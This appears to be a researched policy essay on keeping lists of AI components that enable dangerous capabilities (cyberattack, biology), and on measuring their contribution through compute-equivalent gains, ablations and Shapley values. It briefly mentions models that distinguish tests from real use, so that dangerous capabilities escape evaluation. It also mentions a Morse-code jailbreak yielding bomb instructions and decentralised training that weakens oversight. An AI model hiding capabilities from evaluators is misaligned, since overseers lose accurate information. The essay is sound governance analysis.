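# Lists of the components that enable dangerous AI capabilities, and their use in monitoring, access and publication decisions

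## What a component list is and which decisions it serves

A component list, in AI governance, is a maintained record of the techniques, datasets, tools and narrower abilities that bring a dangerous AI capability within reach, or make it much cheaper to reach. Some components contribute far more than others. An institution that knew which ones matter most could monitor the people working on them, set conditions on their use and hold back certain publications. The idea has no settled name and, as far as the public record shows, no working example. Governments list computer chips and AI companies list the capabilities that worry them, but nobody appears to publish and maintain a list of the components that, together with chips, produce those capabilities.

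### How developers build an AI system

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with over 100 expert contributors, describes compute, data and algorithms as the three inputs to progress at the frontier of AI. Compute means computing resources, which researchers usually measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a processor performs. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Data means the text, images and artificially generated examples from which a model learns. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into ability, and an algorithmic innovation is a new method that yields more ability from the same compute.

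For the models that use the most compute, training compute has grown about fivefold a year and dataset size about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of roughly two to six each year. Algorithms are the hardest of these three inputs to track, because a new training method may fit in a few paragraphs of text, while large amounts of compute take up buildings and draw a lot of electricity.

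Developers start building a model by collecting and cleaning data. In pre-training, they feed billions or trillions of examples to a neural network, a web of simple processing units, over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. After each mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units. These strengths are numbers called "weights". The finished weights are, for practical purposes, the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models, which anyone may download, at around one terabyte, and notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a cluster of only a few.

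In post-training, developers may refine the model by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). One variety, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether the answer is right. Developers also surround models with "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan ahead and act outside the chat window. Inference is the stage when somebody uses the trained model. More compute improves ability at this stage too, because "reasoning" systems work through intermediate steps before they answer.

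Bengio and colleagues observe that AI improvements have come increasingly from post-training and inference, and less from making models larger. This matters for component lists because scaffolding can be built without a data centre, which makes it easier to hide than pre-training a frontier model.

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference with participants from 11 countries. It lists the usual candidates: cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge with both peaceful and hostile uses, psychological manipulation, AI research and development, and autonomy. AI research and development belongs on the list because a system that is harmless in itself could help to build a harmful successor.

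### Lists of capabilities, of components and of items

"Listing dangerous AI" can refer to quite different documents, and automated cyberattack is a convenient example for telling them apart. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, uses a version of this example to illustrate misuse, in which a hacker gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure.

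A capability list would have an entry such as "can carry out a cyberattack with little human help". A company can use it to decide what to test for, but the entry doesn't describe how a developer would produce that capability, on purpose or by accident.

A component list would name what makes such an attack feasible. Plausible entries are reinforcement learning on programming tasks with checkable answers, scaffolding that lets a model run commands, read the output and try again, and perhaps a large collection of worked examples of software flaws. These are only illustrations, and nobody has established that they are the most important components. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks is also a standard way to make a good coding assistant, and most candidate components present the same difficulty of having legitimate uses.

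An item list covers objects and files that someone can ship, copy or withhold. For the cyberattack, these are the chips the developer used to train the model and the file containing the model's weights.

Capability lists already exist. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Some of the lists are short. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces the "initial list of potentially hazardous AI capabilities" of G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi. The list has two entries, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, and leaves out chemical and nuclear risks, loss of control and automated AI research. G42 says it may add autonomous operation and large-scale manipulation, based on near-miss incidents, advice from outside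 experts and changes in industry standards.

There are also item lists that have the force of law. US export controls give each controlled item a code, and 3A090 and 4A090 cover advanced chips and the computers that contain them. A January 2025 rule added a code for AI model weights, 4E091. That May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the entry in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. So in the running example, the chips are on the American list, but the weights, arguably the more dangerous object once they exist, no longer have their own entry.

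There are only suggestions about components, and some are old. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the idea of monitoring computing hardware as fissile materials and chemical plants are monitored, but left open whether other AI inputs would be better suited to monitoring. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) mentioned in passing that policymakers might judge certain machine-learning techniques to present a heightened risk, but did not name any.

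Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) make the most direct proposal in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, where they consider identifying and banning specific lines of algorithmic research, among other measures. They rate the technological readiness of this measure as "medium", which on their scale means it would take significant effort to put into practice. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has also published a draft treaty with a category of restricted research, but no state has adopted it. AI laboratories presumably know a good deal about which of their own methods matter most, but they keep that knowledge as a commercial secret, so it doesn't give outsiders a list they could use.

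### Monitoring, access and publication

Monitoring means finding out who is working on a listed component and how far they have got. Barnett and colleagues propose tracking key researchers' affiliations and locations and, more intrusively, monitoring the computers they work on.

Access decisions determine who may use a model, dataset or tool, and on what terms. Shah and colleagues would restrict models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users. Such arrangements, which let people use something without receiving a copy of it, are generally called "structured access". The November 2026 chip rule extends American export controls from shipments of chips to remote use of computing power in foreign data centres, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. BIS (2026) reasoned that rented capacity in third countries could otherwise defeat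 the existing restrictions.

Publication decisions concern whether to disclose a result, a method, the code or the weights. Researchers can decide differently for different parts of the same project. Song and colleagues think rival companies and countries may well want to warn each other that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse. They add that methods for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

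A component may call for a different answer for each type of decision. Reinforcement learning on code is so widespread that withholding a basic description of it would achieve nothing, and restricting its use would affect most of the software industry. But the owner of an unusually effective training set for finding software flaws could still decide who gets it. A list that recorded only "dangerous" or "not dangerous" would therefore do little to help people make these decisions.

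### The case for listing components

The argument starts from weaknesses in two tools that governments and companies already use, compute thresholds and capability tests.

A compute threshold is a legal trigger at a fixed amount of training compute. The EU AI Act has one, as did a former US executive order. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends thresholds because compute is countable and the trigger can act before a capability appears, but concedes that compute is only an indirect proxy for risk. Algorithms also improve, so the compute needed for a given capability falls over time. If a capability takes *C* FLOP of training today, and efficiency improves by a factor *g* every year, then after *t* years it takes *C*/*g*^*t*. Barnett cites estimates of *g* from 3 to 60. A capability that needs a run of 10^26 FLOP now would need about a tenth of that in two years at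 the low end, or in about seven months at the high end. These estimates differ twentyfold, but even the lowest would make a fixed threshold obsolete fairly soon.

Training-compute thresholds can also miss developers who gain capability without a large training run of their own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three ways to do this. A developer can spend more compute at inference, train a smaller model to imitate a stronger one ("distillation"), or fine-tune an existing model, typically for less than 1% of the pre-training compute. The paper also cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Basing thresholds on inference compute instead doesn't solve the problem, because high-capability inference also needs less compute as algorithms improve, as *Beyond Training* (2026) argues.

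Continuing to update the compute threshold seems right. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends a standing panel of experts for this, and the European Commission can already update the EU threshold without a full vote of Parliament. A panel that lowers a threshold needs to know what has changed since its last meeting and why, so it would need something close to a component list. It would also need to estimate each technique's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the technique's effect.

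Tighter limits on compute would not remove the need either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and that caps probably need legal measures alongside them. Barnett goes further, arguing that governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would likely have to restrict some research. He advocates keeping that option open, and readers who doubt that governments should ever use it will give this part of his argument less weight. But eroding thresholds are a problem for much milder policies too.

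Capability tests have a different weakness because they can't be run until a developer has trained the model. That may be soon enough for a company deciding whether to release a product, and Shah and colleagues want forecasts of when a model will cross a threshold so that safeguards are ready beforehand. But testing after training is too late for a government that wants to prevent the model from existing. Barnett argues that nobody can currently prove to a rival state that a trained model has been deleted, because ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves intermediate versions.

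The tests also miss some dangerous behaviour. Song and colleagues mention a system that gave bomb-building instructions to users who wrote in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed in testing. A list of components would at least direct attention to an earlier stage, when a capability is still being researched.

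### The doubt about recognising them in time

A component list is useful only if someone can identify the important components early enough to make a difference. Past experience gives some reason to doubt that this will happen. Bengio and colleagues describe how general-purpose models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as they grew. That instruction did not look like a component of any dangerous capability, so even a careful list-keeper would have had no reason to include it. Developers now routinely train models to produce such steps, and the resulting reasoning systems account for some of the largest recent gains in mathematics, programming and science.

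Even inside a laboratory, it can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model. Barnett, whose argument depends on restricting research, acknowledges the wider problem that nobody knows what capabilities a system will have before its developer trains it. Governments may learn where a threshold lay only after crossing it. He concludes that they should act early. One could as easily conclude that early lists will contain many wrong entries, and that each will do harm because restrictions on algorithmic research delay the benefits of AI along with the risks.

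The doubt is more serious the less predictable these jumps are, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how predictable they are. It affects publication decisions more than monitoring or access decisions. Monitoring that begins after a technique has been shown to work can still catch later refinements, and the owner of a dataset or model can tighten access later if no copies are in circulation. But researchers have to decide whether to publish when the evidence is thinnest, and they cannot take a paper back once it is published.

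## When a technique or dataset counts as enabling a dangerous capability

Almost every part of an AI system, along with its electricity supply, contributes to what the system can do. A list of everything that contributes would be useless, so whoever keeps one needs a stricter test. Four fairly obvious candidates are whether the capability requires the component (necessity), whether the component is enough by itself (sufficiency), what people could do without it and by when (counterfactual difference), and how much cheaper it makes the capability (cost reduction). All four give wrong answers in cases that a list-keeper would meet in practice.

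### Where the four tests go wrong

A test of necessity would include electricity and exclude nearly every specific technique, because there is usually another way to get the same result. For example, reinforcement learning is now the main way to turn a base model, which has only been through pre-training, into a reasoning system. But *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that gets better answers from the base model itself by using more compute at inference. It nearly matches reinforcement learning on familiar types of task and can beat it on unfamiliar ones. If that result holds up, reasoning ability doesn't strictly need reinforcement learning, but it would be odd to conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't enable it.

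If a component had to be sufficient on its own to produce a dangerous capability, almost nothing would count. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. These techniques often work only once the model is large enough. A file of trained weights comes closest to being sufficient, but even that needs chips to run on, so a list of sufficient components would amount to a list of finished models.

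Counterfactual difference is closer to what a decision-maker wants to know, and companies already use a version of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's threshold for weapons risks, which requires "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". The test fails when two components can do the same job. Suppose two laboratories each publish a good dataset for finding software flaws. If either had withheld its dataset, attackers would have used the other, so by this test neither publication made a difference, even though together they made the attack possible. The slower laboratory can also use the test as an excuse to publish, since its dataset adds nothing to what is already public. The "by when" part is mostly guesswork, because nobody can observe what would have happened if a technique had stayed unpublished.

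Cost reduction is an attractive test because it produces a number, but that number depends on whose costs are counted and which ones. A tenfold saving on a million-dollar project is trivial for a large state but may be decisive for a small criminal group. The techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed need little extra training, but some make each use of the model a hundred times as expensive. Under this test, cheaper electricity would also count as enabling a dangerous capability if the saving were big enough.

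### A definition tied to an actor and a date

These failures all come from saying that something "enables" a capability without specifying for whom, when, and given what else. The working definition below specifies all three.

Let *S* be the other components that an actor can get hold of at a given date, and let *K*(*S*) be the lowest cost at which the actor could reach the capability with them. If no amount of money would be enough, *K*(*S*) is infinite. A component *x* enables the capability for an actor with budget *M* if the actor can afford the capability once *x* is available, so that *K*(*S* + *x*) ≤ *M*, and at least one of these holds:

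- The actor could not afford it before: *K*(*S*) > *M*.
- The component makes it much cheaper: *K*(*S*)/*K*(*S* + *x*) ≥ *r*, where *r* is a factor that the list-keeper has fixed in advance.

Suppose the automated cyberattack costs $20 million to develop without a certain piece of scaffolding and $2 million with it. A criminal group with $5 million gains the capability, because it can now afford the attack. A state with $1 billion could already afford it, but the scaffolding makes it ten times cheaper, which counts as enabling if *r* is 10 or less. A hobbyist with $50,000 still can't afford the attack, so the scaffolding doesn't enable it for them yet.

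Necessity and sufficiency are extreme cases. A component is necessary if *K*(*S*) is infinite for every *S* that leaves it out, and sufficient if *K*(*S*) is finite when *S* contains only that component. Handling the two interchangeable datasets requires letting *x* stand for a group of components. The pair then passes when both are missing from *S*, even though neither dataset passes when the other is already in *S*.

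The definition is useful mainly because it would require anyone who proposes an entry to name the actor, the date and the alternatives the actor already has. I would not expect a list-keeper to calculate *K*, because nobody can do so exactly and converting staff, time and computing power into a single sum of money is crude.

### Substitutes and generality

A component can pass this test and still be a poor entry on the list. Restricting it hinders attackers only to the extent that its best substitute is worse, because they will switch to the substitute. Restrictions have a chance of working on bottlenecks, which are components that the capability needs and that have no ready substitute. A bottleneck may not last, because a restriction gives a competent team a reason to start building a replacement, which might take six months.

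Generality is the other problem, because the more general a technique is, the more harmless users a restriction burdens. Davidson and colleagues distinguish techniques that make a model better at everything, including writing phishing emails, from techniques that add a narrow and possibly dangerous skill, such as connecting a model to robotic equipment that synthesises chemicals. A rough measure of selectivity is the factor by which a component cuts the cost of the dangerous capability, divided by the factor by which it cuts the cost of ordinary work. If a dataset cuts the cost of finding exploitable software flaws by a factor of ten and the cost of writing ordinary software by a factor of two, the ratio is five. A ratio near one gives no reason to single out the component.

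Even a high ratio can be misleading, because a dangerous capability can also have legitimate uses. Defenders look for software flaws to repair them, and the chemistry system that Davidson and colleagues describe could be told to make ibuprofen. Whether a component enables a dangerous capability is therefore a separate judgement from whether it belongs on the list, which also depends on substitutes, selectivity and the value of legitimate uses.

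### Sharing credit between components: an illustration

Suppose an automated cyberattack requires a strong base model (A) and either reinforcement learning on programming tasks (B) or heavy sampling at inference (C). How much of the credit should each component get?

Game theory's standard answer is the Shapley value, a component's average contribution over all orders of arrival. Three components can arrive in six orders, and in each order one arrival completes the capability. B completes it in the order ABC, C completes it in ACB, and A completes it in the other four (BAC, CAB, BCA and CBA). So A gets 4/6, or 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each.

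This favours restricting A. The attack is impossible without the base model, whereas an attacker who loses reinforcement learning can use sampling instead. But if another developer releases an equally strong base model, D, the attack needs A or D, together with B or C. All four components are then in the same position, so each gets 1/4, and restricting A alone doesn't prevent the attack because attackers will use D. A government would have to restrict both base models, or both B and C.

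A's score dropped from 2/3 to 1/4 even though A itself didn't change, so anyone who lists such scores has to recalculate them whenever a substitute appears. The score also doesn't predict what a restriction would do, since A still gets a quarter of the credit when restricting it has no effect.

The calculation also weights every order of arrival equally, but real components arrive in one particular order. If A has been public for years, the only decision left is about B and C. Each then gets 1/2, and restricting one is pointless unless somebody restricts the other.

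### Five hard cases

The transformer is the network design behind most current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a better way to translate. The leading networks of the time processed a sentence one position after another. A transformer relates all positions to each other using a mechanism called attention, which lets the hardware do much more of the work in parallel. The larger version trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors and beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than two points on BLEU, the usual scale for translation quality. The transformer also did well at parsing English grammar. The team said it planned to try images, audio and video and to make text generation less sequential.

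On the working definition, the transformer did not enable a dangerous capability in 2017, since as far as anyone could tell, no actor could have used it to get one, however much it spent. Today it clearly does, but ordinary applications depend on it just as much, so an entry for it would be worthless. I doubt an entry would have been both justified and useful at any time in between. The team that developed the transformer published its code along with the paper, and small early tests would have understated its advantage over an older design, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found grows with compute. It's also unclear how much difference withholding the transformer would have made, because two rival designs, ByteNet and ConvS2S, already processed positions in parallel, although they had more trouble relating distant words.

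FlashAttention is a faster way to compute attention. In the standard method, the processor writes a large table of comparisons between positions to its main memory and reads it back, which takes longer than the arithmetic. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) splits the table into blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory, keeps running totals, and recomputes intermediate values instead of storing them. The result is mathematically identical to that of the standard method. In one test on the language model GPT-2, operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

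Measuring cost in operations therefore misses FlashAttention's benefit. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives it a compute-equivalent gain of 1, meaning no gain, but a practical speed-up of two to four times. Although the technique doesn't change a model's output, Dao and colleagues claim "entirely new capabilities", because the savings let them train on much longer inputs. Their transformers were the first to do better than chance on a long-input test called Path-X. Both descriptions are right, since a large enough saving makes affordable what was out of reach before. This is why the definition treats reach and cost together. FlashAttention counts as an enabling component, but it would be a poor entry on a list, because it speeds up harmless models just as much and combines two established techniques that another team could have combined.

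Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks creates new abilities or only makes existing ones easier to draw out. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) varied how many attempts models had at each mathematics problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds, which suggests that the base models already had the ability. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes this scoring and finds that the gains from reinforcement learning hold at every number of attempts when the reasoning has to be correct as well as the answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning creates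 new abilities, because training on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build chains of reasoning that the base model never produced.

For a component list, I think this dispute matters less than whether the user can check the results. If a model succeeds in 1% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.99^*k*, which is about 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. An attacker with a private copy of the target software can test every attempt, and so can substitute repeated sampling for reinforcement learning. Somebody who needs a long laboratory procedure to be right the first time can't do this, so the same technique may be a bottleneck for one dangerous capability and only a convenience for another. However, these experiments used mathematics and similar tasks, and the pattern may not carry over to weapons or cyberattacks.

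A curated dataset of hazardous biology, meaning results on dangerous pathogens cleaned and labelled for training a model, is the best candidate of the five. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for a biological weapon. Its counterfactual effect depends on where the results came from. If they are new measurements, producing a substitute takes a laboratory, specialists and time. If they were compiled from published papers, a rival can compile them too, and the dataset saves them only the work of curation. Curation can still make a large difference. Davidson and colleagues describe a model that improved sharply at mathematics after fine-tuning on scientific papers processed to preserve formulas that ordinary cleaning would have damaged. The dataset is also selective, since few people outside biology need it.

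Withholding it would still deprive vaccine developers of results that could help them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in unlearning, where removing a capability from a trained model makes it safer but sacrifices some good uses.

Decentralised training spreads a training run over many separate groups of chips with little communication between them. It doesn't give a model any capability that training in an ordinary data centre couldn't. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that such methods may spread capabilities to more actors and that there may be no way to shut down a run spread this widely, but notes that it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with frontier training. Decentralised training could meet the definition in the ordinary way for an actor who can pool many small clusters but can't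 buy a data centre, whereas for a developer who already has one, it only makes the work harder to oversee.

It seems better to keep a separate category for techniques that weaken oversight than to stretch "cost" to include the risk of getting caught. Under that broader definition, decentralised training would count for that developer as well, but so would encryption and renting an office under a false name. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) makes a similar distinction between research that endangers verification and research that advances capabilities. Entries in the two categories are listed for different reasons, and different evidence would justify removing them.

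### Whether single components are the right entries

All this assumes that individual components enable dangerous capabilities on their own. A critic could reply that combinations enable them, and that a list of single entries will mislead its readers. For example, scaffolding that lets a model run commands is harmless around a weak model and may be dangerous around a strong one, so an entry for "scaffolding" alone is wrong in one of those cases.

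Experiments on training efficiency partly support the critic. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from several changes to language models, one at a time and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold saving in compute over an older type of network, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. Components can overlap, and adding up single entries then exaggerates the total. Sanderson and colleagues found much less overlap among three other changes. Multiplying their separate gains predicts a gain of about 3.65, and the combined gain in a small model was 3.48. How much combinations matter therefore varies, and both experiments concern efficiency rather than any dangerous capability.

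The list-keeper can address this by writing combinations or conditions into the entries. One entry might cover scaffolding that runs commands when it is used with a model that passes a stated test of programming skill. Another might cover a base model only as long as no comparable model is public, which accounts for the substitute that changed the answer in the Shapley example.

Entries that name combinations of components are more accurate than entries for single components, but harder to use. Thirty components make 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three, and nobody will test more than a few of them. A researcher generally knows whether she is working on scaffolding, but she may not know whether some company has an unreleased model that would make her scaffolding dangerous, and the company has commercial reasons not to tell her. This uncertainty is a serious defect if the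 list carries legal penalties, because people should be able to tell beforehand whether a rule applies to them. It matters much less if the list only guides monitoring, since the monitoring body can check whether the other components exist. I would therefore name entries after single components, add a condition where there is evidence that it affects whether the component enables a dangerous capability, and accept that some entries will be too broad.

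## Measuring how much a technique adds

To judge whether a component greatly reduces the resources needed to reach a dangerous capability, the people who maintain a list need a unit for measuring the reduction. Researchers mostly use training compute, because they can count it and because performance rises with it fairly predictably. If a technique improves a model as much as using five times the training compute would, its compute-equivalent gain is 5.

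Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function, *f*, such that training with the new method on *C*/*f*(*C*) operations gives the same performance as training with the old method on *C* operations. They use a function because the gain may depend on *C*, so a technique that adds little in a small training run can add a great deal in a large one.

Suppose a capability takes 4 × 10^24 operations to reach, and a law covers training runs above 10^24. A technique with a fivefold gain at that scale cuts the requirement to 8 × 10^23, so the law no longer covers the run. With a threefold gain, the run would still need about 1.3 × 10^24 and the law would still apply. Two techniques with gains of 2.5 each would be enough if their gains multiplied, since 4 × 10^24 divided by 6.25 is 6.4 × 10^23, but experiments suggest that gains don't reliably multiply.

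Davidson and colleagues, who introduced the measure in 2023, instead started from a model that used the technique and asked how much more compute a model without it would need to perform as well. The two versions of the measure can give different numbers for the same pair of methods unless the gain is the same at every scale, so anyone who reports a gain should also state the amount of compute and which method used it.

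### Taking out one component at a time

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or replace one component of a working system and retrain it to see how much worse it gets. In a paper first posted in November 2025 and since revised, Gundlach and colleagues did this with a very small transformer. It had 3.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They counted the compute each version needed to get to the lowest loss that every version could reach. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

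Most single changes gave a gain of less than a factor of two. The largest gain, 1.87, came from rescaling the values inside the network before the attention step instead of after it. Replacing an older optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) with the current standard one gave 1.67, and rotary encoding, a newer way of representing word order, gave 1.44. Different schedules for shrinking the weight adjustments during training made less than 5% difference. The run in the example needs a gain of more than 4 to avoid being covered by the law, so none of these changes would be enough alone.

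The separate gains also overstate what the changes achieve together. In the earlier example, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. For the changes since 2017 alone, the figures are 3.55 and 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so judging modern engines by this test would overrate them. The size of the shortfall is also uncertain. When individual training runs are used instead of fitted trends, the measured gains are 5.9 and 2.7 rather than 7.9 and 1.33.

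Sanderson and colleagues ran similar tests on small GPT-style models of two sizes. They distinguish compute-independent techniques, which help at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs. The compute-independent techniques together gave a gain of up to 3.5. A gain of that size would leave the run in the example just above its threshold, at about 1.1 × 10^24. Because these techniques work on modest hardware, Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restrictions on chips may slow progress but can't prevent all of it.

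Measurements of the same well-known technique can differ a lot. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that rotary encoding improves efficiency by 70%, Gundlach and colleagues found 44%, and an earlier team found 10% to 30%. Gundlach and colleagues expect the benefit to depend on the length of the training texts, and theirs were only 128 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

A technique's history can sometimes show whether it is compute-independent, without a new experiment. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of layer normalisation, another way of rescaling values inside a network. It sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and developers still often use it, so its benefit can't depend on enormous scale. This kind of evidence takes almost no resources to gather, but it only becomes available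 after several years.

### Gains that grow with scale

The compute-dependent techniques that Sanderson and colleagues tested made their smaller models perform worse than the baseline, and matched it only as the models grew. Anyone who screened techniques on small models would have rejected them.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how the transformer's advantage over the LSTM changes with scale. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The researchers trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design, they plotted the lowest loss that any model achieved with a given amount of compute. They then subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the lowest possible loss given that text is partly unpredictable, and fitted a power law to what remained.

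The exponents of these power laws determine how the gain behaves. Let the remaining loss be *A*·*C*^(−*a*) for the old design and *B*·*C*^(−*b*) for the new one. Setting the old design's loss at *C* equal to the new design's loss at *C*/*f*(*C*) gives

*f*(*C*) = *k*·*C*^(1 − *a*/*b*),

where *k* is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the gain grows roughly as *C*^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. A transformer without the improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, which suggests that those improvements don't depend much on scale.

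The transformer's measured gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the gain to about 77 at the compute levels of 2017 and 352 at those of 2023, when, by their estimate, the typical notable model used 1.3 × 10^22 operations.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. Kaplan scaling, influential advice from 2020, was to use most of any extra compute for a larger model. Work published in 2022, known as Chinchilla scaling, found that model and data should grow in proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction had improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 by 2023, assuming that developers had followed the earlier advice. They acknowledge that, for many models, outsiders don't know which approach the developers used.

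The total reconstructed gain over an LSTM at 2023 compute levels is a factor of about 3,360. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for a factor of about 1,309, and all the scale-independent changes for a factor of only 2.6. Because these gains multiply, shares are calculated from logarithms, so the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for log 1,309 divided by log 3,360, or 88%, of the total.

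The 88% figure is more reliable than the 3,360 figure. The final experiments took three days on eight older GPUs, and the extrapolation extends to several orders of magnitude more compute than Gundlach and colleagues used to train any of their models. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than they measured, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, but the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of it across that range.

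Researchers also disagree about which techniques are scale-dependent. A mixture-of-experts model consists of many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues give this design a constant gain of 2, taken from the literature, while Sanderson and colleagues class it as compute-dependent and put its gain at about 7. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, cites one paper with a gain of 7 at 10^22 operations and another with a gain of 20 at 10^20. In both papers, the gain increases with compute. If those results are right, scale-dependent techniques account for more than 88%.

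Better algorithms have therefore helped large developers more than small ones. At 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues think a decade of algorithmic progress may have amounted to a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give for hardware. This is another reason to name the actor in each entry of a component list, since a technique that puts a capability within a frontier laboratory's reach may do little for a group with a few rented processors.

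Scale dependence also affects how long a cap on training runs would remain effective. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a cap of 10^24 operations in its draft treaty, along with restrictions on research, partly because it expects the compute needed for a given capability to fall by a factor of three each year. Forethought argues that this rate is too high for a world with a cap, because much of the past decline came from larger training runs. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, it compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 with the 155-fold gain that would have occurred if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. The transformer accounts for almost all of the 155-fold gain. If Forethought is right, a cap would remain effective for longer than MIRI expects, which weakens the case for adding restrictions on research.

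If compute keeps growing, a technique like the transformer would become harder to keep secret each year, because every increase in compute makes its advantage more obvious. Even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by so much that a competent team would almost certainly notice.

### Why estimates for the transformer range from 7 to 77

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how fast language models had become more efficient since 2012. Researchers have since cited quite different figures for the gain that Ho and colleagues attributed to the transformer. Some cite a gain of 7.2, while Gundlach and colleagues cite 60.

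Both numbers appear in the paper, but only 7.2 is its own estimate. Ho and colleagues quote the other, 61, from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 translation model to do equally well on a test of English-to-French translation.

The 7.2 comes from a statistical model of 103 transformers and 127 other networks, all tested on predicting English text. The model adjusts for each network's year of publication, to allow for general progress, and estimates that the loss is 4.6% lower if the network is a transformer. This corresponds to a compute gain of 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The two figures therefore differ in the task, in the design the transformer is compared with and in what counts as general progress. A 2014 translation model is a weaker baseline than the average non-transformer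 published in the same year as the transformer.

Ho and colleagues warn that their method can't give reliable figures for specific innovations, and recommend experiments instead. Experiments also give a range of figures. For the transformer, Sanderson and colleagues get 20 to 50 from the original translation results, and Gundlach and colleagues get 7.9 to 77 depending on scale, before they extrapolate beyond 2017. A list entry such as "transformer: 7.2" or "transformer: 60" is almost useless unless it also gives the task, the scale and the design the transformer was compared with.

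### Post-training, inference and data

Davidson and colleagues made the first broad set of estimates for post-training enhancements. Their five types are:

- teaching a model to use tools
- changing the prompt
- adding scaffolding
- generating several answers and choosing among them
- producing better data for fine-tuning

Most of the studied enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would have.

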